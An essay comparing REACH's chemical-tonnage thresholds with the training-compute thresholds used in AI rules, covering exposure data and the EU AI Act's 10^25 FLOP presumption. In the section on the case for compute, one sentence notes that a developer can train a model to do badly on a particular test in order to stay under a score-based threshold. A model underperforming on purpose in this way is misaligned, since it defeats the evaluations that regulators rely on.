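# Market-Volume Triggers and Development-Input Triggers for AI Obligations

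## How a law decides who must supply safety evidence

Most laws that require evidence of safety set a threshold in some quantity that an official can check, and require the evidence only from those who cross it. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, sets its thresholds in tonnes, so the more of a substance a company makes or imports in a year, the more data it must supply. Most government rules for advanced AI models use training computation instead, so a developer must meet more obligations once the total arithmetic used to train a model passes a set amount. Tonnage measures how much of a product enters the economy, while training computation measures the effort that goes into a model before anyone has used it.

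A trigger consists of a measured quantity and a value above which a legal duty applies. REACH has a market-volume trigger, which is based on how much of a product companies supply or how many people use it. The AI rules mostly have a development-input trigger, which is based on the resources a developer used to make the product. Both kinds rely on proxies, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for something hard to measure. Nobody can directly measure the danger of a new solvent or a new language model, but a manufacturer knows how much it shipped and a developer knows, at least roughly, how much computation it used.

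### REACH and "no data, no market"

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) is known as REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a company may not make a substance in the EU or put it on the market there until it has been registered, where the law requires registration. Article 6 requires any company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance per year to register it. The company, called the registrant, sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier that identifies the substance and describes its uses, how to handle it safely, and what studies have found about its physical properties and its effects on people and wildlife. The law requires more data as the yearly quantity rises through four ranges, called tonnage bands.

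The slogan slightly overstates the law. Companies need not register substances below one tonne, and ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) lists whole or partial exemptions for waste, radioactive substances, polymers and ingredients of medicines and food, among others. Under the older system, public authorities had to show that a substance was risky. The 2006 law made industry responsible for the safe use of chemicals, and the article *REACH* identifies this reversal of the burden of proof as the law's most distinctive feature. According to ECHA, regulators check that each dossier is complete, then concentrate on spot checks and problem areas. The framework seems likely to last for some time. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported that on 27 April 2026 the responsible commissioner told members of the European Parliament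 that there would be no proposal for the long-postponed revision.

### What an AI developer makes, and when

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The EU's AI Act uses the term in this sense, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* supply technical criteria for it. Developers make such a model by training it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, chosen sets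 of examples and with rewards for good answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), although people in the field also use "compute" for the speed of chips and for the chips themselves.

Inference is running the trained model to get an output, such as a trip itinerary. Some people do this through a chat window. Others use a product that a company has built on the model, which sends it requests through an API (an interface for other software). A shop's customer-service chatbot may use another firm's model this way. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model), or keep the model for its own staff (internal deployment). These routes lead to different numbers of users, even though the amount of computation spent on training is the same.

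### Hazard, exposure and the two proxies

Chemical regulators conventionally distinguish hazard from risk. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* gives the formula "Hazard x Exposure = Risk", where hazard lies in the intrinsic properties of a substance and exposure is how, and in what concentration, people or other organisms come into contact with it. The European Environment Agency gives the example of an acid, which may be corrosive wherever it is but threatens health only if people come into contact with it.

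Suppose a substance injures one in every 100,000 people who handle it. If 10,000 people handle it, the expected number of injuries is 0.1. If ten million people handle the same substance, the expected number is 100. A second substance, ten times as harmful but handled by a tenth as many people, also gives 100. In practice, harm also depends on the dose each person gets, but risk still grows with hazard and exposure together.

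The concepts of hazard and exposure also apply to AI, with some adjustment. A model's hazard is the harm it is able to do, for instance by helping someone break into a computer network. Its exposure is how many people come into contact with that hazard, and how much. Some writing on AI safety uses different definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The chemists' version is more useful for comparing triggers because it separates what a thing can do from how far it has spread. The Swedish Chemicals Agency points out another advantage for substances, which is that hazard data are valid anywhere in the world, while exposure depends on local conditions and has to be estimated again for each place.

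The idea to test is that tonnage is a proxy for exposure and training compute is a proxy for hazard. The preamble to REACH supports the first half. It ties data requirements to volumes because these "provide an indication of the potential for exposure" of people and the environment (*Corrigendum to Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2007). The Swedish Chemicals Agency likewise advises governments that, where detailed exposure data are missing, the volume that companies make, import or sell may serve as a first estimate.

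*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from a group of academics, observes that policymakers have used training compute as a proxy for some combination of greater capabilities, greater risk of misuse and greater downstream harm. Capability can be read as part of hazard, while downstream harm combines hazard and exposure. But the number of operations in a training run is the same whether ten people or a billion later use the model. If compute tracks exposure at all, it does so indirectly, because a company that has spent heavily on a model usually wants customers for it.

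If tonnage is a proxy for exposure and compute is a proxy for hazard, each kind of law measures one factor in risk and largely misses the other. A tonnage trigger covers harmless substances along with toxic ones. ECHA says the legal definition of a substance includes many that typically pose little or no risk. A compute trigger covers a large model that hardly anyone uses and misses a small one that is widely used.

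Much of the evidence a REACH registrant must supply concerns hazard, such as whether the substance is flammable, poisonous, or harmful to fish. Tonnage does not have to predict hazard, because the tests measure it. It only has to identify the substances that are worth the cost of testing. Training compute, by contrast, has to predict what the tests will measure when it triggers a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities. If the prediction is too low, nobody is obliged to run the tests. A tonnage threshold can also miss a very toxic substance that companies make in small amounts, but this happens because tonnage ignores hazard, not because it estimates hazard badly.

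The preamble to the 2006 law, in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives a second reason besides exposure for starting the duty only above a certain volume. The threshold is meant to enable companies "to carry the associated burden". A firm that sells a thousand tonnes of something can presumably pay for more studies than a firm that sells two. Similarly, building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a high compute trigger falls mostly on developers with money. This matters when judging either trigger, because a quantity that is a poor guide to danger may still be a decent guide to who can afford the tests.

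The two triggers also treat research differently. According to the preamble to REACH, scientific research normally uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, so it needs no special exemption from registration. For larger-scale development work with a limited number of customers, the European Parliament and Council added a five-year exemption, which the agency can extend. REACH therefore mostly does not regulate substances until they leave the laboratory for the market. With AI, the expensive part is development, and a development-input trigger is designed to apply at that stage.

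### Four families of trigger

Tonnes and FLOP are two of the many quantities a law could use to decide who must supply safety evidence. Bommasani and colleagues use the word "threshold" for a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. They sort the quantities a law on AI could use into four families and match each family with a precedent from another field.

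| Family | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US rules on recording workplace injuries partly exempt firms with ten employees or fewer |
| Cost | Computation spent on building the model | US Clean Air Act permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
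| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU Digital Services Act duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

The classification is useful, but the precedent based on a plant's air emissions fits it poorly, because tons emitted are not a cost of building anything and are closer to a measure of exposure. The list omits REACH's tonnage trigger, which fits best in the impact family, although it measures supply rather than use.

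Training compute and the price of a training run both belong to the cost family of triggers. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set its price threshold at $100 million. Only triggers in the model family are meant to measure hazard directly. A law that could rely on them would hardly need compute as a proxy for hazard.

All four share a defect. Most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but a trigger takes effect at a single value. A Biden administration executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A model trained with 0.99 times that amount is for practical purposes as dangerous as one trained with 1.01 times, but only the second crosses the threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for presuming that a model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose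 models.

### Three tests of a good trigger

A quantity may suit a law's purpose and still be useless in practice. Bommasani and colleagues propose three practical considerations, which work well as tests.

Determination time is the earliest moment at which anyone can know the quantity. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for the chips. It can get test results only once there is a model to test, and it can count users only after release. Forecasts reduce these differences but do not eliminate them. An early determination time warns a company that a duty is coming. A late one limits what the duty can require, since a law cannot sensibly tell a developer how to manage its training data if the developer learns that the law applies to it only after the model is on sale. A chemical maker usually has more warning than an AI developer whose product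 suddenly becomes popular, because it plans its output and can predict when it will reach the next tonnage band.

The next test is measurability, meaning how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. Disagreements over method can stall a law. Mass does well on this test. Bommasani and colleagues think training compute also does fairly well, given existing accounting methods, although newer training practices are complicating the calculation. User numbers depend on who counts as a user. For the shop's chatbot, that could be the shop, which pays for access to the API, the several thousand customers who typed questions into it, or both.

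A figure is externally verifiable if someone outside the company can check it. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many concluded that they had nothing to do. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a safety test, but they may need the data centre operator's cooperation to check training compute, and they may be unable to observe the size of a training dataset at all.

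Even a quantity as simple as mass has to be checked by someone. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, reports on 2,603 inspections in 29 European countries. One in three substances in the imported mixtures that inspectors checked lacked the required registration. The figure comes from a targeted enforcement project, so it does not estimate the rate for the whole market, and the paper does not separate importers who misjudged their tonnage from those who ignored the law. According to the paper, enforcement is difficult partly because more and more goods arrive as parcels sent straight to consumers, and inspectors struggle to examine enough of them.

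## What REACH tonnage measures, and how well it tracks exposure

REACH has four tonnage bands, which start at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Article 12 lists the data a company must submit in each band, and every threshold is set in tonnes "per manufacturer or importer" rather than by the total for the European market. The requirements accumulate, so a company that imports 150 tonnes must submit everything it would at 15 tonnes, plus the data added at the 100-tonne threshold.

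Botham, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals*, set out the human-health studies band by band and counted the registered substances in each. In simplified form:

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main human-health studies added | Registered substances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation and skin allergy, tested without animals; gene mutation in bacteria; a single oral dose in animals | 4,901 (39%) |
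| 10 to 100 | Gene damage in mammalian cells; a single inhaled dose; 28 days of repeated doses; a screen for effects on reproduction | 2,857 (23%) |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 days of repeated doses; effects on unborn young in one species | 2,346 (19%) |
| 1,000 or more | Effects on unborn young in a second species; a longer reproduction study; cancer and year-long studies if earlier results call for them | 2,335 (19%) |

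The four counts total 12,439, but Botham and colleagues report over 20,000 substances in the full database, so the percentages are best read as shares of the substances assigned to a band.

The tonnage requirements in the table are defaults, which predictions of hazard and information about exposure can change. In the lowest band, only new substances and certain older ones need the full set of studies. *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* (Rudén and Hansson, 2009) describes two groups of older substances that need them. The first group includes substances whose molecular structure, or other evidence, suggests that they cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, or that they persist and build up in the environment. The second includes substances that have widely dispersed or consumer uses and also look likely to be hazardous in some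 way. For the remaining older substances, a company supplies only physical and chemical facts such as the melting point and flammability. At 100 tonnes and above, the company sends ECHA a proposal for the additional tests and can argue that some are unnecessary, for instance because of how people come into contact with the substance. Writing before any of the registration deadlines for older substances had passed, Rudén and Hansson expected this flexibility to avoid needless testing but make the results of the law harder to predict.

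### A count of supply, company by company

Suppose three importers each bring 8 tonnes of the same solvent into the EU every year. All three stay in the lowest band. If one importer brings in all 24 tonnes, it falls in the second band, where the default requirements include a 28-day study and a screen for effects on reproduction. The total is the same in both cases, and presumably about as many people handle the solvent. The effect is stronger at the bottom of the scale, where a hundred importers with 0.9 tonnes each could bring in 90 tonnes without registering.

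Article 11 reduces this problem by having companies that register the same substance submit data jointly, so the studies one large registrant pays for cover the whole substance, but this does not help when every importer is small.

One reason to count tonnage separately for each supplier is that a firm can work out its own tonnage from its invoices but usually can't find out how much its competitors ship. Another is that a rule based on the market total could make a firm that imports two tonnes pay for new tests because other firms sold more. But a per-supplier trigger measures the size of each supplier's business in a substance, which is only loosely related to how much of the substance is in circulation.

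Under REACH, the more of a substance a company makes or imports, the more it must test. Articles 5, 6 and 12 apply to these tonnes whether or not the company sells them. A company that makes 50 tonnes and exports all of it, or uses all of it up inside its own plant, has still made 50 tonnes. (REACH does require less data on some intermediates, which are substances that a factory makes only to convert into others.) Tonnage therefore measures supply at the point where a substance enters the economy, whatever happens to it afterwards. Counting a substance that never leaves the factory makes sense because it can still harm the people who work there, but its tonnage doesn't show how much of it consumers encounter.

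The count can also miss consumer exposure, because some chemicals arrive inside finished goods such as furniture and toys. Better control of chemicals in such goods was one of the six improvements Rudén and Hansson wanted.

The lawmakers themselves called tonnage only an indication of *potential* exposure. Botham and colleagues, who are toxicologists, explain the premise that higher tonnage makes it more likely that more people will be exposed to larger amounts of a chemical. They call tonnage a "pragmatic but clearly imperfect surrogate" for exposure.

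Half of the ten people who wrote that paper work for Syngenta, BASF, Dow or Unilever, companies with an obvious interest in what tests the law requires. Yet their main complaint is about missing knowledge. By their count, 81% of the substances lack full evidence on at least some of the effects of long exposure, on cancer, and on fertility and development. They do not conclude that industry has failed to evaluate those substances properly, because many may have uses that involve only brief contact, for which short-term tests could be enough. They argue that a list of studies based on tonnage cannot show which ones those are. People may be in daily contact with a low-tonnage substance for years and hardly touch a high-tonnage one.

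### From tonnes produced to micrograms absorbed

In *Intake to Production Ratio*, Nazaroff, Weschler and colleagues (2012) measured the mismatch between tonnage and exposure for nine chemicals in the United States. They estimated how much of each chemical the whole population took in and divided that by the amount companies produced or imported. A ratio of one part per million (ppm) means that people took in one gram for every million grams produced or imported.

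The production figures came mostly from reports that manufacturers file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. For intake, Nazaroff and colleagues worked backwards from urine samples that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had collected in a national survey. The laboratory reports how many micrograms of a chemical, or of its breakdown product, there are for each gram of creatinine, a waste product that the body excretes fairly steadily. The calculation is then:

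daily intake = (micrograms per gram of creatinine) × (grams of creatinine excreted per day) ÷ (fraction of the chemical that leaves in urine) × (a correction for the different weights of the original molecule and its breakdown product)

For methyl paraben, a preservative, the survey average was 247 micrograms per gram of creatinine, and an average person excretes 1.54 grams of creatinine a day. The laboratory measures methyl paraben itself, so no weight correction is needed. Nobody had published what fraction leaves the body in urine, so Nazaroff and colleagues assumed that all of it does. The estimated intake is therefore 247 × 1.54, or about 380 micrograms a day. If some leaves by another route, the true intake is higher.

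The two extreme ratios follow from a single division each:

- Bisphenol A: 5.6 micrograms taken in ÷ 9.8 grams produced, per person per day, is about 0.0000006, or 0.6 ppm.
- Methyl paraben: more than 380 micrograms taken in ÷ less than 0.0021 grams produced is more than 0.18, or over 180,000 ppm.

So a gram of methyl paraben was around 300,000 times as likely to end up in somebody's body as a gram of bisphenol A. Here are all nine:

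| Chemical | Production (grams per person per day) | Intake (micrograms per person per day) | Ratio (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | 9.8 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Butyl benzyl phthalate | 0.30 | 35 | 120 |
| Di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate (DEHP) | 0.82 | 550 | 670 |
| Di(n-butyl) phthalate | 0.094 | 71 | 760 |
| para-Dichlorobenzene | 0.094 | 97 | 1,040 |
| Di(isobutyl) phthalate | 0.0030 | 20 | 6,800 |
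| Diethyl phthalate | 0.094 | 730 | 7,700 |
| Triclosan | 0.014 to 0.044 | 350 | 8,000 to 24,000 |
| Methyl paraben | under 0.0021 | over 380 | over 180,000 |

Of the nine chemicals, the one with by far the highest production had the lowest intake. Three shared the same production estimate, 0.094 grams, yet people took in about ten times as much of one of them (diethyl phthalate) as of another (di(n-butyl) phthalate). Production was therefore a very poor guide to how the chemicals ranked by intake.

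Nazaroff and colleagues attribute the spread to how the chemicals are used. In 2003, manufacturers turned 72% of the bisphenol A consumed in the United States into polycarbonate plastic and another 21% into epoxy resins. Most of the original molecules become part of the solid material, and only small amounts escape later, when the plastic or resin breaks down or releases leftover bisphenol A. Some of the resin lines food cans, where a little bisphenol A can get into the food, but some of these materials go into car bodies, which don't touch food. Methyl paraben goes into food, cosmetics and medicines, so people swallow it or rub it on their skin when they use these products as intended.

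The reporting categories in the American data allow a rough comparison with REACH. National production of methyl paraben was below 500,000 pounds (about 227 tonnes) a year, so even a company that made all of it would have stayed out of REACH's top band. Production of bisphenol A was over a billion pounds, hundreds of times the threshold for that band. Yet the average American took in at least 68 times as much methyl paraben as bisphenol A. The intake figures do not measure hazard.

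The study's limits affect how far to trust the extremes. Companies that made less than 25,000 pounds of a chemical did not have to report it, so real production of methyl paraben may have been higher and its ratio lower. For several other chemicals the agency published only a broad range, which makes the ratio uncertain by a factor of a little over two, but that is trivial compared with a factor of 300,000. The nine chemicals are also not a random sample, because Nazaroff and colleagues favoured ones that the body excretes quickly and that are found in consumer products and furnishings. The ratio is also an average, so one gram in one person counts the same as a milligram in each of a thousand people. For triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient of some soaps and toothpastes, people at the 95th percentile had about 40 times the median level in their urine.

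### Where tonnage does well

The same paper, by Nazaroff and colleagues, also contains evidence that tonnage can track exposure over time. It cites a study of German university students in which estimated intake of DEHP, a softener for plastics, closely followed production from year to year between 1988 and 2004. Other researchers found much the same for di(n-butyl) phthalate. In the United States, the ratios of intake to production for five phthalates changed by only 34% on average between 2001–2002 and 2005–2006. As long as a chemical's uses don't change much, exposure changes roughly in proportion to production.

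Tonnage thus tracks changes in exposure to one substance fairly well, but it is a poor guide to differences in exposure between substances. REACH uses it for both. When a company's output of a solvent grows from 80 to 120 tonnes, the company must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs, which is sensible because exposure has probably risen too. But REACH also requires less of a company with 80 tonnes of a skin-cream preservative than of one with 1,200 tonnes of a plastics ingredient, even though people may well be more exposed to the preservative.

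Even for a single substance, the relation between tonnage and exposure varies by country. The DEHP ratio in Germany was 30 to 60 ppm, about a tenth of the American figure, possibly because Europe restricted its uses earlier. Exposure can also lag behind tonnage. Long-lived products such as vinyl flooring can release DEHP for years or decades, so people's intake this year comes partly from tonnes shipped long ago.

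### Adding structure and use

If use explains the gaps, a regulator who knows both tonnage and use should estimate exposure much better. Nazaroff and colleagues suggest rough ranges for the ratio. It should approach a million ppm for ingredients that people swallow, meaning that nearly all of the substance ends up in people. They put personal-care ingredients at 10,000 to 100,000 ppm, indoor sprays and pesticides at 100 to 10,000, and additives in plastics at 1 to 1,000. If 100 tonnes of a substance went into personal-care products, 1 to 10 tonnes would end up in people, compared with 100 grams to 100 kilograms if it were used as a plastics additive. The researchers offer these ranges only as a first screen, to pick out which of some 30,000 commercial chemicals deserve a closer look.

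Another way to improve on tonnage is to combine it with a chemical's molecular structure. The modelling framework PROTEX-HT needs only that structure and the yearly tonnage to estimate how much of the chemical escapes over the life of products, how it moves through homes and the outdoor environment, and how much people absorb. In a test on 95 organic chemicals sold in the United States, 79% of its predictions of human exposure were within a factor of ten of estimates based on measurements in people, and 97% were within a factor of a hundred.

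A good deal of the predictive power comes from chemical structure, which determines whether a molecule evaporates, dissolves or clings to dust, so the result supports tonnage as a measure of exposure less than it first appears to. The errors are also large relative to REACH's tonnage bands. Each band covers a factor of ten, and about a fifth of the predictions were off by more than that. The predictions are useful for ranking thousands of substances but rather coarse for deciding which company must pay for a cancer study.

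Wambaugh, Setzer and colleagues (2013), in *High-Throughput Models for Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization in the ExpoCast Project*, tested which information best predicts exposure. They predicted exposure to 1,936 chemicals, partly with models that follow a chemical through the wider environment and partly with a simple marker for whether it has indoor or consumer uses, and checked the predictions against urine measurements from the American survey. Information on use was the best predictor. The chemicals detected in people generally had consumer or indoor uses. A year later the same research effort produced a simpler method, which adds a few use categories to production volume. It ranked nearly 8,000 chemicals using five pieces of information about each, such as whether it goes into consumer products or is a pesticide. Scientists know very little about most of the ten highest-ranked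 chemicals.

On its own, then, tonnage puts a ceiling on exposure, because people cannot for long take in more of a synthetic chemical than companies supply. It also gives fair warning when exposure to a familiar substance is growing. It cannot tell a regulator how far below the ceiling the real figure lies, and for the nine American chemicals that distance ranged from a factor of less than six to a factor of more than a million. A yes-or-no question about consumer use would narrow the range considerably at little cost, and REACH already puts such a question to older substances in its lowest band. (A count of people who use an AI model has a similar gap, since some of them ask it one question a month and others rely on it all day.)

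### The argument over low tonnages

The ceiling is least reassuring at the one-tonne floor, where it matters most. If a company made just under a tonne of a substance a year and all of it ended up in the bodies of the EU's roughly 450 million people, each person would take in about 6 micrograms a day. That is slightly more than the average American's intake of bisphenol A, from an industry that made hundreds of thousands of tonnes. This is an extreme case, since even personal-care ingredients probably lose 90% or more before they reach the body, but it shows that exposure to a substance made in quantities under a tonne isn't necessarily negligible. Very toxic substances can also fall below the floor, and Rudén and Hansson regard the floor as one of the compromises that made the law easier to put into practice.

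In comments on the planned reform of REACH, the Netherlands (2022) argued that the time for this compromise had passed. Starting with the largest volumes was reasonable in 2007, but fifteen years later those substances had been registered, and the obvious next step was to consider smaller volumes. The Dutch government called one tonne "relatively high from a risk perspective" and asked the Commission to assess the costs and benefits of lowering the floor to 100 kilograms. The EU's earlier scheme for new substances had required a basic set of data above that amount, so REACH had loosened the rules in this respect. The government also pointed to a separate EU inventory, in which companies report how they classify and label their chemicals. Some substances there have many entries but no REACH registration, which suggests that they are on the market in small quantities.

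Part of the Dutch case concerns nanomaterials, whose particles are extremely small. Their makers will often stay below the one-tonne floor, and the particles' surface area may explain exposure or hazard better than their mass. The Netherlands also wanted companies to report tonnage separately for each use. Given what Nazaroff and Wambaugh found, that could improve tonnage as a proxy for exposure more than a lower floor would. Lowering the floor from 1,000 kilograms to 100 changes the trigger by a factor of ten, while differences in exposure due to use run to factors of hundreds of thousands.

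Others would keep the one-tonne threshold but require more information above it. Rudén and Hansson proposed that companies making or importing one tonne or more of a substance a year should supply roughly what REACH now requires from ten tonnes. Botham and colleagues would fill the gaps in the lower bands with newer methods, such as cell tests and computer models, which could make the information cheaper and reduce animal testing. They concede that these methods are still weak at assessing the harms that the lower bands' requirements don't cover, such as cancer and the effects of long exposure, because these harms can arise in so many ways.

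The objection to all of these is cost. The Dutch government accepted that lower thresholds would require extra investment in the short term and wanted that weighed against the benefits to health and the environment. By 2026, political support had shifted away from stricter requirements. In its June background paper for ministers, the Council of the European Union said that energy prices and foreign competition were putting pressure on the chemical industry and that companies wanted stable rules above all. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reported that industry associations welcomed the Commission's decision in April to drop the full revision and that civil society groups opposed it. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had already rejected a first version of the draft in September 2025, according to the National Law Review.

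The remaining route is comitology, a procedure that lets the Commission amend the technical annexes of REACH without a new law from Parliament and the Council. Those annexes list the studies for each band, so the Commission could still ask for more data at low tonnages. As of September 2026, it was not yet clear which of the earlier proposals the Commission would take forward (Lorusso, 2026, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*). One candidate is an adjustment for people's combined exposure to many chemicals, which REACH largely ignores because it assesses substances one by one.

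Other chemicals legislation has kept moving. Ministers approved a simplification law in November, but The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) describes it as covering the labelling of chemicals, cosmetics and fertilisers. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the European Chemicals Agency* (2026) amends REACH, though its main subject is the agency. The Dutch proposal would be harder to adopt than a requirement for extra studies, because the one-tonne floor and the per-company count are in REACH's articles rather than its annexes. Changing either would take the kind of full legislative procedure that the Commission has just declined to open.

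## What training compute measures, and what it leaves out

A chemical company can read its yearly tonnage off its invoices. An AI developer has to calculate its training compute, but for most language models the calculation is short. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, offers this approximation:

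training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025).

Suppose two models each learn from 15 trillion tokens:

- 100 billion parameters: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP
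- 200 billion parameters: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the smaller model is just under it and the larger one is over. Neither calculation includes the number of users.

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only the parameters in use. A 200-billion-parameter model that uses half its parameters for each token therefore comes out at 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

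The other method calculates training compute from the hardware used. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. If 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second run at 40% of it, they do 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish training the smaller model in 26 days. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

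The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute and expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. That is close enough for most models, because training runs differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but not for the 100-billion-parameter model. Its estimate is 9 × 10^24, and 30% more than that is 1.17 × 10^25, so the true figure could lie on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

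### Which operations count

The preamble to the AI Act refers to the cumulative computation behind a model, including pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and generating synthetic data (training material that another model has produced). The Commission generally wants providers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and generating publicly accessible synthetic data.

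These rules can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model uses an older model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens, then keeps the best one trillion for training. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 10 trillion tokens take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. All of that compute counts, including the part used for discarded text, and it raises the total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the same synthetic text were publicly available, the developer could exclude the compute used to generate it, and the total would stay at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

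Erben and colleagues would have left out most synthetic data, since a developer can reuse it to train other models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published their study and said that work of this kind had informed the guidelines, but the Commission chose differently on this point. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for counting only pre-training, reasoning that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and that companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used around 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, and acknowledged that they would not have expected this a year earlier.

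The total can depend heavily on the definition of training compute. AlphaGo Zero, an older program, learned the game of Go by playing against itself. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss over 99% of the operations. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, and they note that similar methods are now appearing in language models.

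The Commission also guards against splitting, which can keep several small importers in a low band under REACH. A provider that builds one model from the weights of ten others, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, should add up their training compute and report at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component for some such combinations, because the abilities of the parts do not simply add together. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide computation.

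### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

A general-purpose model carries systemic risk under the AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

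A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include user numbers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

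The Commission can change the compute threshold by itself, through a delegated act, unlike the one-tonne floor in REACH. It has been under pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that as of April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change.

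The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), dated 10 September, still lists the 10^25 threshold as in force. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also seem unchanged, since their web page still offered the July 2025 version in May 2026.

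Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, set a US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Companies developing models above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute indicates how risky a model may be. As developers use more compute for training, a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, falls in a regular way that researchers describe with scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Each of these links is an imperfect correlation, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

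They add that people will probably use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more. If so, compute tracks exposure as well as hazard. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because two equally capable models can have very different numbers of users, depending on their price and on which phones and office software include them.

The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to defend. Providers can tell early that they will cross it, usually by the time they assign chips to the final training run, which Erben and colleagues think happens a few days to two weeks before the run starts. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a worse model. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to avoid, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test.

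A compute threshold also exempts small developers, at least for a while. Heim and Koessler estimated that in 2024 the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They also cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. On that trend, the 10^25 run would now cost about $3.5 million, so a fixed threshold gradually covers companies with less money.

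Cloud companies could confirm a developer's estimate of its training compute without seeing the model, because they know how many chips a customer rents and for how long. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it compares, including the EU's, rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical check.

Erben and colleagues suggest asking each provider for both kinds of estimate and treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach, but a provider that halved both figures would pass this check. Data from cloud companies would be better evidence, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own the data centres they use.

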